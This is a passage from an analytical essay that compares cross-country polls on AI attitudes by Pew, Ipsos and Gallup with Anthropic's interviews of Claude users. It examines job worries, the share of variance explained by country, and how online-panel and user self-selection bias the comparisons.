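The two press accounts of Pew's survey differ on where excitement about AI exceeds concern. TechSpot lists only Israel, while АПН adds Ghana (where 27% were more excited than concerned), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Excitement may have led by so little in those four countries that TechSpot's writer treated them as ties.

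A country can look less worried than the United States without being any more enthusiastic. The Bangladeshi figure is about the same as the American one, 9%, so if concern in Bangladesh is even lower, most people there must have chosen the middle answer or had no opinion.

The same applies to jobs. In Mexico, 44% expected fewer jobs, far below the American 71%, but only 9% expected more, so pessimists outnumbered optimists by about five to one. The ratio was about fourteen to one in the United States, while in Nigeria the two groups were nearly equal, at 26% and 27%. Of the three publics, only Nigeria's could be called hopeful about jobs, and Mexicans differed from Americans mainly in being less certain.

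People in poorer countries also don't generally expect AI to be the equalizer that the entrepreneur in Cameroon described. In all 37 countries, more people told Pew that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than said it would narrow it. Pakistan had the largest share who said AI would narrow the gap, at 24%.

### How wide are the gaps?

The gaps between countries are much wider in the polls than in the interviews. This table compares worry about jobs in the polls with the share of interviewees in the matching regions who raised a concern about jobs and the economy. A minus sign means the figure was higher in the second place listed.

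| Comparison | Gap in the poll | Gap between regions in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Nigeria (Pew) | 45 points | 6.4 points |
| United States and Mexico (Pew) | 27 points | 6.1 points |
| South Korea and Nigeria (Pew) | 50 points | 3.7 points |
| United States and the Philippines (ISSP) | −14 points | 5.3 points |

The gaps are smaller in the interviews partly because a regional average smooths out its most extreme countries, and because fewer people mention a concern in an open conversation than when a pollster asks about it, which limits how far apart the percentages can be. But the gap is also smaller as a ratio. The American figure in Pew's poll is 2.7 times the Nigerian one, while the North American figure in the interviews is only 1.35 times the one for Sub-Saharan Africa.

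Claude users in different countries may also be more alike than the general populations of those countries. According to TechSpot, wealthier and better-educated people in many of the middle-income countries Pew Research Center surveyed were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because less wealthy and less educated people were more often unsure. In Pew's 2025 analysis, people in middle-income countries needed only to have reached upper secondary school to count as better educated.

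Suppose 70% of people in a rich country expect fewer jobs, regardless of education. In a poorer country, 30% of adults are better educated, and 60% of them expect fewer jobs, compared with 35% of the rest. The poorer country's overall figure is then 42.5%, 27.5 points below the rich country's, but the gap among better-educated people is only 10 points. A chatbot company that interviewed mainly educated users in both countries would find a gap close to 10 points, even if it sampled its users perfectly.

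Age could work in the same direction. Nacinovich (2026) reports in *El contundente pronóstico de los jóvenes* that 51% of young Mexicans expected fewer jobs, compared with 30% of older ones. If Claude's Mexican users are young, they belong to the more pessimistic age group.

#### Five to seven per cent

Even in the polls, most disagreement is between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes.

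They used a statistical model that gives each country its own tendency to answer "worried" and measures how much those tendencies vary. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between countries, the usual formula for their share of the total is

$$\text{country share} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

The second term in the denominator, about 3.29, is the variance that this kind of model assumes among people within a country. A country share of 5% gives a $\sigma$ of 0.42, and 7% gives 0.50. Both values of $\sigma$ are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of worried to unworried people. If 60% of people are worried in the average country, about 48 to 50% would be worried in a country one $\sigma$ below the average, and about 70% in a country one $\sigma$ above.

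So 5 to 7% is compatible with a range from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines.

In Anthropic's interviews, region accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in sentiment, roughly a tenth as much. The comparison is loose, because countries vary within regions and the survey programme did not ask for an overall view of AI. But the direction agrees with the table above. If anything, the interviews seem to understate the differences between publics.

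### Who answers an online poll in a poorer country?

Agreement between Anthropic's results and a poll is more convincing if the two reached different kinds of people. In poorer countries, online polls often reach people similar to those Anthropic interviewed.

To join an online panel, a person needs a regular internet connection, a device, enough reading ability to fill in forms, and some way of finding the panel. Most adults in rich countries meet these conditions, but in poorer countries those who do are more likely than other adults to live in cities, have more schooling and earn more. Pollsters can weight the answers by age, sex and region, but a young woman on the panel in a provincial town may still have little in common with a young woman in a nearby village who has never been online.

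These people are also the most likely to use Claude. The overlap could mislead, for example, in a hypothetical country where educated city-dwellers make up 30% of adults and 70% of them are positive about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else.

| Sample | Educated city-dwellers in the sample | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 49% |
| Online panel | 80% | 64% |
| Chatbot users | 95% | 68.5% |

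The panel's figure and the chatbot company's are both at least 15 points too high for the country, even though the panel's is within 5 points of the company's and seems to confirm it. An interviewer who visited randomly chosen homes would get close to 49%.

Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, 70% of workers with higher incomes said that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54% of workers in low-income households. A panel with too many well-off people will therefore overstate how useful workers find AI.

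The bias can also make a country look more negative. Better-educated people in many middle-income countries are more likely to expect job losses, so an online panel there could make the public look gloomier about jobs than it is. On that question, the panel would understate the gap between rich and poor countries.

Online pollsters can avoid this problem by paying to include people who are offline. Between 2016 and 2024, Pew gave tablets and data plans to members of its American panel who had no internet at home. Doing the same in rural Nigeria or India would cost far more relative to a face-to-face interview, and would introduce people to the internet just before asking them about technology.

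Respondents in face-to-face polls may be polite to the interviewer, as they may be to Claude, and many will have heard too little about AI to have a settled view. But they aren't being interviewed by the product they're asked about, and people without a smartphone can take part. Pew's figures for Nigeria and Brazil therefore deserve more weight than Ipsos' regional averages, even though Nigeria's support Anthropic's pattern and Brazil's don't.

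### More use, more worry

American polls show that people who use AI heavily are more positive about it than people who don't. The relationship seems to reverse between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

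The ecological fallacy is a danger here too, because something else about rich countries, such as more office work or more news about layoffs, could make everyone there more worried. News may well play a part, since people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to reduce jobs, and more than half of Pew's respondents in Japan, Germany, France, Britain and several other rich countries had heard a lot. If hearing about AI makes people worry, people in poorer countries may become more worried as they hear more. But people who already worry may pay more attention to the news.

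The polls can also test whether Claude's users in poorer countries are unusually keen on AI compared with the public around them. If self-selection created the gap between richer and poorer regions, $k$ in the formula used earlier for India and Britain should be larger in the poorer regions.

The value of $k$ appears to be smaller for Nigeria than for the United States. If "more excited than concerned" counts as positive, 25% of Nigerians are positive, and $k$ would have to be about 9 to produce a sample that is 75.8% positive. The same calculation gave 19 for the United States. Even if 85% of Nigerian interviewees were positive, well above the regional average, $k$ would be only 17. Pew's strict wording inflates both countries' values of $k$, but it would have to inflate the American one far more to reverse the order.

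The same share of Brazilians and Americans were more concerned than excited, so if everyone else counts as positive, both publics are 48% positive. Anthropic's figures of 71% for Brazil and 66% for the United States would then require a $k$ of about 2.7 and 2.1 respectively. Brazilian interviewees could therefore be more positive than American ones because Claude users in Brazil are unusually keen, whereas in Nigeria the public itself seems to be more positive.
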